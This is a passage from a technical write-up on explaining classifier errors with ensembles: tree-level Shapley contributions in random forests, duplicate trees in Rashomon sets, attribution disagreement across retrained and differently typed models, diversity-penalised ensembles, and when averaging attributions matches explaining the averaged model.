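Averaging over many trees can reduce this problem, since different trees split in different orders. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) includes a proof that, for binary features, path-based contributions converge to Shapley values in an infinite ensemble of fully grown trees with completely random splits. Ordinary forests choose the best split from a random subset of features, so the theorem doesn't cover them, let alone a group of trees selected for their votes. Computing Shapley values for each tree with TreeSHAP is safer, and nothing else in the procedure has to change, because the forest's Shapley values are the mean of its trees' values.

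### Keeping only the trees that voted for the wrong class

Applying the selection rule to a forest means averaging the contributions of only the trees whose leaf favours the wrong class $w$. How these averages relate to the forest's output depends on how the forest combines its trees.

In the original design, each tree has one vote. Palczewska and colleagues show that if each leaf contains training examples of only one class, the average root share plus the contributions equals the share of votes. Every tree that voted for $w$ then ends at 1 and every other tree at 0. The restricted scores and their root share therefore add up to 1 whether 51% or 99% of the trees voted for $w$, so the vote share is needed to show how close the decision was.

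scikit-learn, a Python library, averages the trees' probabilities and doesn't count votes. Mueller (2017), in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point*, points out that when nothing limits the trees' growth, every leaf gives a single class 100%, in which case the two rules agree. They can disagree when the developer limits the trees' depth or sets a minimum leaf size. Trees that voted for another class then also add to the probability of $w$. Here is another invented borrower who repaid, scored by ten such trees:

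| Mean over trees | Four voting default | Six voting repayment | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root share | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Change of address | +0.45 | +0.10 | +0.24 |
| Income | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Arrears | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Probability of default | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A forest that counted votes would have classified this borrower correctly by six to four. A forest that averages probabilities predicts default at 0.60. The restricted scores add up to 0.90, so they no longer match the output they are supposed to explain. With $M$ trees, of which the set $S$ voted for $w$, the full account is

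$$p_w(x) = \frac{|S|}{M}\Big(\bar r_S + \sum_i \bar a_{S,i}\Big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m \notin S} p_w^{(m)}(x),$$

where $\bar r_S$ is the mean root share in $S$ and $\bar a_{S,i}$ the mean contribution of feature $i$. In the example, the first term is 0.36 and the second is 0.24, so 40% of the probability of default came from trees outside the group.

Whether those six trees supported the error depends on which quantity is being explained. They added to the probability of default, but they added more to the probability of repayment. This reduced default's margin over repayment, but not enough to prevent the error. An explanation based only on the four trees that voted for default leaves this out, so both groups are worth reporting when a forest averages probabilities.

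*Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021) describes LionForests, a method that selects trees in a similar way, though for predictions in general, not specifically for errors. It explains a prediction with an if-then rule built from the paths of trees that voted for the predicted class. The rule is meant to guarantee the prediction regardless of the values of the features it leaves out. With two classes and simple voting, the guarantee requires only a majority of the trees, so if 89 out of 100 trees voted for the class, the rule can cover 51 of their paths and ignore the rest.

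With three classes, a rule built only from the trees that voted for the winning class can fail. In the paper's example, 45 trees vote red, 35 blue and 20 green. A rule that fixes only the red trees' paths lets the green trees change their votes, and if 11 of them switched to blue, blue would win by 46 to 45. LionForests therefore keeps 91 paths, including 11 from green trees. If blue was the true class, the green votes are part of why the forest erred, since switching 11 of them to blue would have reversed the result. Scores averaged over the red trees can't show why the green trees didn't vote blue.

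The vote share also means something different here than in an ensemble of separately trained classifiers. It estimates how often a new *tree* would make the error, not how often a new forest would. Once the training data is fixed, the trees are independent random draws, so if 88% of a large forest votes for the wrong class, another large forest grown from the same data will almost certainly repeat the mistake. Testing whether the error depends on the particular training sample requires growing forests from different samples. Palczewska and colleagues grew 100 forests of 500 trees, training each forest on a different random two-thirds of a breast tumour dataset, and concluded that the contributions for an unseen tumour were reliable. But every tree in their original forest had classified that tumour correctly, and contributions could well be less stable for an input on which the trees disagree.

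### Which pixels made a two look like an eight

One can also study a forest's errors by looking at which leaves inputs end up in, without following the splits. The proximity of two inputs is the share of trees that put them in the same leaf, and their proximity distance is one minus that share. *Explicating feature contribution using Random Forest proximity distances* (Whitmore, George and Hudson, 2018) uses these distances to score binary features. The method flips one feature, runs the changed input through the forest, and measures how its distances to the training examples have changed. If flipping a pixel moves an image away from the training images of eights, the pixel's original value kept it close to them.

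The researchers applied this method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after reducing every pixel to black or white. A forest of 1,000 trees reached 97.05% accuracy on the test images, misclassifying 295. The paper's example is a two that the forest classified as an eight. One map shows the pixels that favoured "eight" and another shows those that favoured "two", much as a pair of Grad-CAM heatmaps does for a neural network. A third map shows the squared difference between the first two, which the researchers interpret as the change needed to correct the classification. Squaring removes the sign, so a pixel that favoured "eight" looks the same as one that favoured "two" by an equal amount, whereas plain subtraction would have distinguished them.

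The scores have a similar weakness. The formula squares each change in distance, then adds the squares for training examples of other classes and subtracts those for examples of the same class. A flip that moves the image towards the other classes therefore scores the same as one that moves it equally far away from them. Whitmore and colleagues also describe closeness, the average distance to each class before and after the flip. It preserves the direction of the change and seems a better basis for explaining an error.

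The signs carry some information in practice. In the same paper, one forest predicted whether chemicals have a high octane number and another whether they have a high cetane number, two fuel properties that tend to move in opposite directions. Across 126,360 pairs of feature scores, the signs were opposite in 69% of cases, compared with the 54% expected if the two sets of signs were unrelated. This evidence concerns predictions in general. For misclassified digits there is only the one worked example, and the paper doesn't report testing whether flipping the highlighted pixels together makes the forest recognise the two.

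Restricting this analysis to the trees that voted "eight" would probably be a mistake. If their leaves are pure, the image shares them almost entirely with training eights, so there is very little proximity to the twos to measure. The map for the true class therefore has to include the trees that voted "two."

### Trees that are copies of each other

Many of the trees that repeat an error may be the same classifier in different forms, so a large group of them may be weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. A tree that checks $X_1$ and then $X_2$ can make the same predictions as one that checks them in the reverse order. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted such copies in Rashomon sets. These sets can be listed in full for small trees, and the researchers used the TreeFARMS algorithm to find every tree up to three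 splits deep whose score, which penalises errors and extra leaves, was within 0.02 of the best.

| Dataset | All trees | Without pointless final splits | Different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest after prison) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (acceptance of an offer) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

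A final split is pointless if both branches lead to the same prediction. Removing the trees with such splits still leaves many copies, and only 8% to 20% of the original trees are distinct classifiers.

Trees with identical predictions make the same errors, so counting each one separately inflates the apparent agreement. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025) gives an example from COMPAS in which nine near-optimal trees produce only four different sets of predictions, or classification patterns. Suppose six of the nine trees shared one pattern and misclassified a particular person, while the other three patterns were right. Two-thirds of the trees would repeat the error, but it would appear in only one of the four patterns.

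Their remedy is to run every tree on the same set of examples, group the trees whose predictions are all identical, and keep one tree from each group. Grouping by error rate would not work, because two trees can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. McTavish and colleagues offer a stricter version that needs no examples. They rewrite each tree as a logical formula, simplify it as far as possible, and treat two trees as copies if the simplified formulas match, which guarantees that the trees agree on every possible input. Trees grouped by their predictions on a sample may still disagree on other inputs, and trees that disagree on just one example are placed in separate groups.

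The evidence that removing copies improves the results is mixed. McTavish and colleagues tested it on a method that pools feature importance over Rashomon sets. On artificial data with a known answer, it brought the importance scores 22% to 23% closer to the truth. On COMPAS, it shifted the distribution of scores by a small but statistically significant amount. When Nguyen and colleagues chose which examples to label next, keeping the copies sometimes worked slightly better. They suggest this is because complex patterns can be drawn as more trees and so get more weight. Neither team measured the effect on explanations of errors.

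If only one arbitrary tree is kept per group, the explanation can depend on which one, because path-based contributions depend on the split order. Two copies that make identical predictions can therefore give different scores for the same error. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, each equals 1 half the time, and a tree predicts the positive class only when both are 1. For an example where both are 1, the tree gives +0.25 to the feature it checks first and +0.50 to the other. Averaging the scores within each group and then across groups would remove this dependence and still give each pattern equal weight. Shapley values computed purely from a tree's predictions are the same for exact copies, so any copy can be kept. The form of TreeSHAP that Lundberg and colleagues describe can still differ slightly between copies when features are correlated, because it fills in missing features from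 the example counts at the tree's own nodes.

Whether to remove copies depends on how the trees were produced. In a complete list of near-optimal trees, the number of copies reflects only how many ways the same classifier can be drawn as a tree, not the input or the data. In a random forest, a pattern appears often because the training procedure produces it often, and each copy votes. Removing copies from a forest would misstate both how it reached its decision and how likely a new tree is to repeat the error.

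## Why members with the same answer can rely on different features

Separately trained members, unlike many near-optimal trees, are not copies of each other, and they can reach the same wrong answer through different features. How often they do depends on the data, the type of model and which parts of training were random.

### Two features with the same information

Suppose two features always have equal values in the training data, $x_1 = x_2$, and a linear model outputs the log-odds $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. On the training data this equals $(w_1+w_2)x_1$, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Training can find the best sum, but the data don't determine how to divide it between the two weights. The derivatives of the loss with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal for every example, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference $w_1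 - w_2$ keeps its starting value. The random starting weights therefore determine how much the trained model relies on each feature.

Here are three such models on two new inputs. The baseline is zero, so each attribution is a feature's weight times its value. For both inputs, a positive total means the model predicts the wrong class.

| Model | Weights | Both features mislead, input (1, 1) | Only the first misleads, input (1, −1) |
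|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 0.2 | +1.8, +0.2 (total 2.0, wrong) | +1.8, −0.2 (total 1.6, wrong) |
| B | 1.1, 0.9 | +1.1, +0.9 (total 2.0, wrong) | +1.1, −0.9 (total 0.2, wrong) |
| C | 0.2, 1.8 | +0.2, +1.8 (total 2.0, wrong) | +0.2, −1.8 (total −1.6, right) |

On the first input, all three models repeat the error with identical output, but A's error comes almost entirely from the first feature and C's from the second. The mean gives each feature about 1.0, which describes only B well. On the second input, the selection rule drops C, and the first feature contributes most in both remaining models. This is true however the weights are divided, because a model gets that input wrong only if $w_1 > w_2$. So in this toy case, keeping only the members that repeat the error resolves the disagreement when the redundant features conflict, but when both features mislead, every member repeats the error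 and the disagreement remains.

Penalising the squared weights in the loss, a small and common change to the training procedure, can remove the ambiguity. The penalty shrinks the difference between the weights towards zero, so every run moves towards the even split.

Real features are rarely identical, but many are strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, whose absolute correlation they put at about 0.7 to 0.85. Retraining the model can rank either one first. They explain that gradient boosting is prone to this because it builds trees one after another, each fitting what the earlier trees left over. Whichever feature the first tree happens to split on therefore takes most of the shared signal and leaves little for the other. Under idealised assumptions,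 they derive that the favoured feature's importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, one of two equally informative features would appear about 2.8 times as important as the other. They argue less formally that the imbalance fades as trees are added to a random forest, where the trees don't build on each other.

The main theorem, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, is weaker than it sounds. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, of course no single ranking fits both, but each model's own ranking can still be correct for that model. The results also concern importance over a whole dataset, not the attributions for one error.

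Redundant features don't always make members differ, though. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made tiny coloured images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule alone can classify every image, but their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. An ensemble of such networks would have agreed almost perfectly on which pixels mattered, and that agreement would have reflected what this kind of network learns easily more than what the images contain.

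### Starting weights, batch order and dropout

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness that normally vary together: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and the units that dropout switches off at each step. For each source, they trained a pool of 100 networks in which only that source varied. They also trained a pool in which all three varied. Every pool used dropout, and where they held it fixed, all the networks had the same units switched off at each step. They repeated all of this for four batch sizes on five datasets.

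| Dataset | Task | Network | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | 26 spoken letters, 617 sound features | Two hidden layers | 86% |
| Optical digits | 10 handwritten digits, 64 features | Two hidden layers | 95–96% |
| Waveform | 3 kinds of wave, 21 features | Two hidden layers | 83–85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 kinds of clothing, images | ResNet-20 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object, images | ResNet-20 | 86–87% |

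From each pool they kept the networks whose test accuracy came within a set tolerance of the best, trying tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. This is a practical stand-in for the Rashomon set. They then compared attributions between pairs of these networks, but only where both predicted the same class for the same input. The attributions came from four methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which blanks out parts of the input and records the change in output) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time). The measure of agreement was the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two attributions have in common,

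$$S_k = \frac{|I_k(a^{(1)}) \cap I_k(a^{(2)})|}{k},$$

where $I_k(a)$ is the set of those features and $k$ was 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of all the features.

Networks that differed in their starting weights generally overlapped least, and letting everything vary gave similarly low overlap. Networks that differed only in example order or only in dropout overlapped more. This pattern was much the same across the four methods and the different values of $k$, and it was clear on the three tabular datasets but weaker on the images. The toy model above behaves the same way, since reordering its examples can't change how it divides the weights. The paper reports the overlaps only as graphs, without numbers, so readers can use its text to rank the sources of variation but not to conclude, for example, that two networks share 60% of their top features.

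The figures given in the paper's text are about predictions. At least two of the retained networks disagreed on up to about 50% of test inputs for CIFAR-10, but typically on less than 20% for Fashion-MNIST. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights often left the fewest networks within the tolerance but produced the most disagreement among them, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ.

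Apicella and colleagues didn't report shared errors separately, but averaged them with the cases where both networks were right. As a rule of thumb, when one retrained network errs, another repeats the error at most about half the time. Two networks with 83% accuracy would then share an error on at most about 8.5% of inputs and predict the same class on about 83%, so shared errors would make up at most about 10% of the same-class pairs. At 96% accuracy, the limit is about 2%. The overlap on shared errors could therefore be higher or far lower than the reported averages without changing the graphs much.

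Two unrelated attributions share 25% of their top quarter of features on average, by chance alone. For the top 10%, the expected share is 10%, whether that means about 307 values, as on CIFAR-10, or a handful, as on a small table. Apicella and colleagues suggest that accidental agreement is likelier on CIFAR-10, but the number of features changes only the scatter around the average. The overlap on images could be higher if all the maps tend to score the middle of the picture highly, where the object usually is, and this would be worth ruling out.

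An ensemble built to explain errors should probably vary the starting weights, because varying only example order or dropout will tend to understate how differently the members could have worked. The exception is when developers start from a fixed set of pre-trained weights and would do so again if they retrained, as many would. Their future models would share most of that starting point, so an ensemble meant to represent those models should share it too.

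Some apparent disagreement between members comes from the explanation method. Programs that estimate Shapley values by sampling can give different scores for the same model on two runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, changed the model's random seed while holding the explainer's seed fixed, and then did the reverse. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while rerunning the explainer caused more on the larger ACS Income and GMSC datasets. A quick check is to explain the same member twice. If those two attributions differ about as much as the attributions of two different members, there is not yet evidence that the members rely on different features.

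### Agreement within and between families of model

An ensemble can also mix different types of model, which an analyst may need to do when every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how mixing types affects attributions. The study trained three gradient-boosting models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, with three random seeds each. It kept the test inputs on which all five models predicted the same class, an average of 68% of them, and compared how each pair of models ranked the features by Shapley value. It compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

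Across 93,510 comparisons, two tree-based models had a mean correlation of 0.676. A tree-based model and the logistic regression had one of 0.415. A further experiment added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
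| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana's explanation is that only some model families can represent interactions between features. In a linear model, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, whatever the values of the other features. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can give education a larger score for an experienced person than for a beginner. A logistic regression on the same features must give both people the same score for the same education. The two models can still put both people in the same class. More data won't close this gap, because the linear model can't represent the interaction.

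Models that make the same prediction can differ even in their top features, which are the ones people would act on. For 200 people in the Adult income dataset for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction, the top three features differed in at least one place 99.5% of the time. XGBoost consistently relied more on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied more on years of education, sex and age. If some of those predictions were wrong, a developer looking for the cause would start with different features depending on which model they examined.

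The results don't fully support the paper's title, however. Pairs of neural networks agreed hardly more than pairs from different families, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain this. The main comparison also used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling method, KernelSHAP, for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the difference in explainers. LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. When the study used it for every model on five of the datasets, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the fall to LIME's linear approximation making all models look more alike. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of using the same explainer for every model.

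In the result the paper treats as its strongest, XGBoost models trained on identical data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. With its default settings, XGBoost uses every row and every feature at each step, so a new seed normally produces the same model. The main study used default settings, and if this experiment did too, the 1.000 probably comes from comparing a model with itself. The sample code that Caraker and colleagues provide for building an ensemble also changes only the seed, so anyone who copies it should first check that the 25 models actually differ.

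Thackshanaramana didn't separate correct predictions from shared errors either. Inputs on which five models agree are likely to be easier than average, which leaves even fewer errors among them. The study does offer a simple score that one could apply to errors. For $k$ models that agree on an input $x$, it is the mean rank correlation over all pairs,

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(a^{(i)}(x), a^{(j)}(x)\big).$$

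A fifth model agreed with four others 89% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same datasets as these percentages, so the percentages may be optimistic. If $R$ is computed over only the members that repeat the error, a low value would suggest that their mean attribution describes few of them.

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast between architectures for images. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze six pre-trained image networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict how authentic people had judged AI-generated pictures to be. They repeated the training ten times per network, each time with new starting weights for the add-on and a new split of the 1,367 pictures. Grad-CAM heatmaps from the same network had mean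 correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Correlations between different networks were much lower. With a method that masks patches of pixels, the correlations between networks were close to zero, except for 0.35 between VGG-16 and the closely related VGG-19.

Much of the agreement between retrained copies of each network arose because they shared a frozen part that produced the same feature maps every time. The study is therefore better evidence that architectures differ than that retrained copies agree. Its networks also predicted ratings, not classes, so it contains no misclassifications. The closest analysis tested whether pictures with larger prediction errors had less consistent heatmaps, and the correlations were weak and not significant.

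The two VGG networks had some of the most consistent heatmaps, at 0.99, but their predictions tracked image quality. After the researchers removed the effect of quality, the correlation between the networks' predictions and human authenticity ratings was 0.01 for one and 0.03 for the other. Heatmaps can therefore be stable because the networks consistently rely on the wrong feature. That is a failure for a psychologist who wants to know how people judge authenticity, but someone diagnosing errors would want to find a stand-in that every retrained copy relies on, since it can cause errors.

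Summaries over many images may also be steadier than single heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions, scores the regions, and correlates the scores between models trained for different purposes. The correlations stayed stable when ResNet50 and InceptionV3 were retrained with new seeds, even though individual attribution maps can vary from seed to seed. This gives some support for averaging over a group of similar errors, but less for explaining a single error.

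### Training members to rely on different features

Retraining reveals only the features that ordinary training tends to select, which in the coloured-image task were always the corners. Researchers have developed several ways to force members to rely on different features. The methods described here date from 2017 to 2023.

Ross and colleagues train the members one after another and keep each new one away from the features that earlier ones used. Their loss adds a penalty on input gradients:

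$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term rewards correct answers and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ small. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the network should not depend on feature $d$ in training example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The find-another-explanation procedure goes as follows.

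1. Train a network with every $A_{nd}$ set to 0.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training data. Set $A_{nd}$ to 1 wherever a gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one for that example. They often used $c = 0.67$, which marked 2% to 5% of the gradient values.
3. Train a new network with this penalty.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the marked set and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

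On the coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither rule and did no better than guessing. Ross and colleagues suggest that the number of networks one can train before this happens roughly measures how redundant the data are.

The researchers also show that the penalty can deal with a known cause of errors. They added a grey patch to a corner of each handwritten digit, with a shade that revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% on the ordinary digits, and the gradients pointed to the patch when the network predicted 3 rather than 7. Penalising the gradients overcame this reliance on the patch.

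Later methods train all the members together and penalise similar attributions. Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, wanted an ensemble that an attacker couldn't fool with a single altered image. They take the gradient $s_m$ of each member's output for the true class and add the term

$$\log \sum_{m<l} \exp\big(\cos(s_m, s_l)\big)$$

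to the training loss, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity: 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The most similar pairs weigh most heavily in the sum.

Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, use Grad-CAM heatmaps in place of gradients. At each training step, they run a batch of labelled images through all $N$ networks, compute every network's heatmap $S_k$ for the labelled class, and take the mean cosine similarity over all pairs. They then update the networks together to reduce

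$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{(k)} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k<l}\cos(S_k, S_l),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{(k)}$ is the ordinary classification loss of network $k$. They usually trained five networks, with $\lambda$ at 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.005 for the other image datasets.

These penalties don't all mean the same thing by "different". Mucsányi and colleagues describe another version, from *Predicting is not Understanding*, which penalises the *squared* cosine between input gradients and so favours right angles. With only two features it is easy to see what each penalty allows:

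| Gradients of two members | Cosine | Squared cosine | Features each relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | One each, different |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | Both features |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | Both features |

The plain cosine is lowest in the last row, where both members depend equally on both features and differ only in the direction of their response. The squared cosine is the same in the first two rows. Rectified Grad-CAM heatmaps have no negative values, so a cosine of zero means that the highlighted regions don't overlap. The heatmap penalty is therefore the most suitable of the three for finding members that rely on different parts of an image, although the coarseness of the heatmaps limits it.

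Dereka and colleagues compared the diversity method with ordinary ensembles and three other diversity methods, and found that its members' heatmaps for the predicted class were the least similar. The correlation between members' errors hardly changed, however. It was 59.3% on CIFAR-10, against 58.9% for an ordinary ensemble, and 61.4% against 62.9% on CIFAR-100. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. On ImageNet, the correlation was 93.8% against 93.7%. The networks' average error rates also barely changed.

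The members still fail on the same images, but they may now rely on different regions, which would help explain errors by showing several ways to reach each mistake. Alternatively, the penalty may have changed the heatmaps more than the networks. It acts directly on the explanation, and two classifiers can make identical predictions with unrelated gradients. The published results don't show which interpretation is right. Testing this would require covering the highlighted regions and checking whether each network's answer changes.

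### Alternative routes to an error

Both features are misleading on the toy input described earlier. If the original model is A, which relies almost entirely on the first feature, an ordinary ensemble might consist entirely of models like A. Training a new member to rely less on the first feature would produce a model like C, which makes the same mistake by relying on the second.

C is useful to a developer who wants to repair the classifier, because it shows that deleting the first feature and retraining would not fix A's error. The new model would rely on the second feature and get the same input wrong. But C does not explain how A made its error. The second feature contributed 0.2 of A's total of 2.0, and averaging A with C would raise that feature's apparent share from 10% to 50%.

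Forcing members to differ also makes it misleading to count how many repeat an error. In an ordinary ensemble, the share of members that repeat an error estimates how often retraining would reproduce it. When a penalty pushes members to use different features, that share depends on the penalty's strength and on which features it discouraged, both of which the developer chose. It makes more sense to count repeated errors in an ordinary ensemble and report the penalized members separately, as possible alternatives.

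The steered members also have to be good classifiers. In a two-class task, a network that guesses will repeat an error half the time, so the third network in the coloured-image experiment would have joined the error-repeating group for about half of all mistakes, with an attribution that was mostly noise. Dropping members whose accuracy is clearly below the original's, before selecting those that repeat the error, excludes most of these noisy attributions. A weaker penalty avoids the loss of accuracy but may leave a network using a mixture of the old and new features, as Ross and colleagues found over a wide range of settings. Its attribution then doesn't isolate a second route to the same answer.

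## Averaging the scores or explaining the averaged model

Two methods produce a single set of scores from several ensemble members. Score averaging computes feature importance for each member and takes the mean. Model averaging first combines the members into one predictor by averaging their outputs, then computes feature importance for that predictor. The two methods give identical results for the most common attribution methods, as long as the scores aren't processed before averaging. Their results can differ greatly for loss-based importance, and the main study of which method is better examines that case.

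### When the order makes no difference

Let $A_i(f)$ be the attribution that a method gives to feature $i$ when it explains the output $f$ at the input $x$. The method is linear if $A_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha A_i(f) + \beta A_i(g)$ for any two outputs $f$ and $g$. Applying this to the averaged output $\bar f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m$ gives

$$A_i(\bar f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A_i(f_m).$$

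The left side is model averaging and the right side is score averaging, so they agree for every linear method.

Gradients are linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which doesn't depend on the model, and integrates along a path that is the same for every member:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\bar f) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{\partial f_m\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{IG}_i(f_m).$$

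Sundararajan and colleagues list linearity among the method's desirable properties, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use it as one of the conditions that uniquely identify the method.

For Shapley values with a fixed baseline, the averaged model's $v(S)$, its output when only the features in $S$ are present, is the mean of the members' values. The Shapley formula adds and subtracts these with weights that don't depend on the model, so the averaged model's Shapley values are the means of the members' Shapley values. This equality also holds when $v(S)$ is averaged over many replacement values instead of using one baseline, but only if every member uses the same distribution of replacements. If an analyst explains each bagged member against its own resample of the data, the equality no longer holds.

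The equality holds for any group of members, including the error-repeating members $S$. Their mean attribution is therefore the exact explanation of a single model, the average of the members in $S$. Every member in $S$ gives the wrong class a higher output than any other class, so their average does too and always makes the error. The average of all $M$ members, however, may well classify the input correctly.

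"The averaged model" is still ambiguous, since one can average logits or probabilities. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. In a two-class problem, suppose three members give the wrong class probabilities of 0.999, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean probability is 0.47, so averaging probabilities classifies the input correctly. The mean log-odds is 1.38, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80, so averaging logits does not. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), though, averaging logits was more accurate than averaging probabilities for every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a dataset of actors expressing emotions. Calibrating the members' probabilities first narrowed the gap.

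### Processing steps that break the equality

Analysts often process attributions before averaging or displaying them. The three steps below are nonlinear, so the result can depend on whether they come before or after the averaging. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Member A | Member B | Process, then average | Average, then process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | +2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rectification | +3 | −5 | 1.5 | 0 |
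| Scaling two scores to sum to 1 | 6.0, 2.0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.69, 0.31 |

Averaging the absolute values of the scores can make a feature look important even when it has no net effect on the averaged output. The mean of the absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean, and the two are equal only when no members disagree about the sign.

Grad-CAM rectifies its maps with a ReLU. In the table, the region counts against the wrong class in the averaged model, with a score of −1, but the mean of the two rectified maps shows it as support. Without the ReLU, the averaged model's map is the mean of the members' maps, provided all the heatmaps have the same grid. This is because each member's output depends only on its own feature maps, so the gradient of the averaged output with respect to one of those maps is $1/M$ times that member's own gradient. Averaging the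 signed maps and then applying the ReLU once therefore gives the rectified map of the averaged model.

Scaling each map separately gives every member the same total influence, however small its scores were. In the example, this reverses the ranking of the two features. By linearity, the mean of the scaled maps exactly explains a weighted ensemble in which members with small attributions get large weights. Such weighting may be reasonable if the scales of the members' logits differ arbitrarily, but the weights change from one input to the next, and no ensemble in use works that way.

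Mixing up logits and probabilities causes a less visible mismatch. Suppose that a two-class ensemble averages its members' probabilities $p_m$ for the wrong class, but an analyst explains their log-odds $z_m$ and averages those attributions. From the derivative of the softmax, which *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) gives for any number of classes,

$$\nabla \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)\,\nabla z_m .$$

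A member with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.0099, while one with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.24, about 24 times as much. The analyst's average weights them equally, so it explains an ensemble that averages logits rather than the one that made the prediction. Attributing whatever quantity the ensemble averages fixes this.

The same algebra gives a justification for the softer variant of the selection rule, which weights each member by its probability for the wrong class. If the attributions are gradients of the log-probability, the softer variant is exactly the gradient of the log of the averaged probability:

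$$\nabla \log \bar p_w = \frac{\sum_m p_w^{(m)}\,\nabla \log p_w^{(m)}}{\sum_m p_w^{(m)}} .$$

For an ensemble that averages probabilities, then, this weighting follows from how the ensemble makes its predictions.

Majority voting is also nonlinear. Suppose that two members vote for the wrong class whenever $x_1 = 1$, and a third does so whenever $x_2 = 1$. At the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the mean attributions are 2/3 and 1/3, which correctly explain the share of votes. But the first two members always form a majority, so the final label depends only on $x_1$ and its attributions are 1 and 0.

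### The cost of explaining a vote

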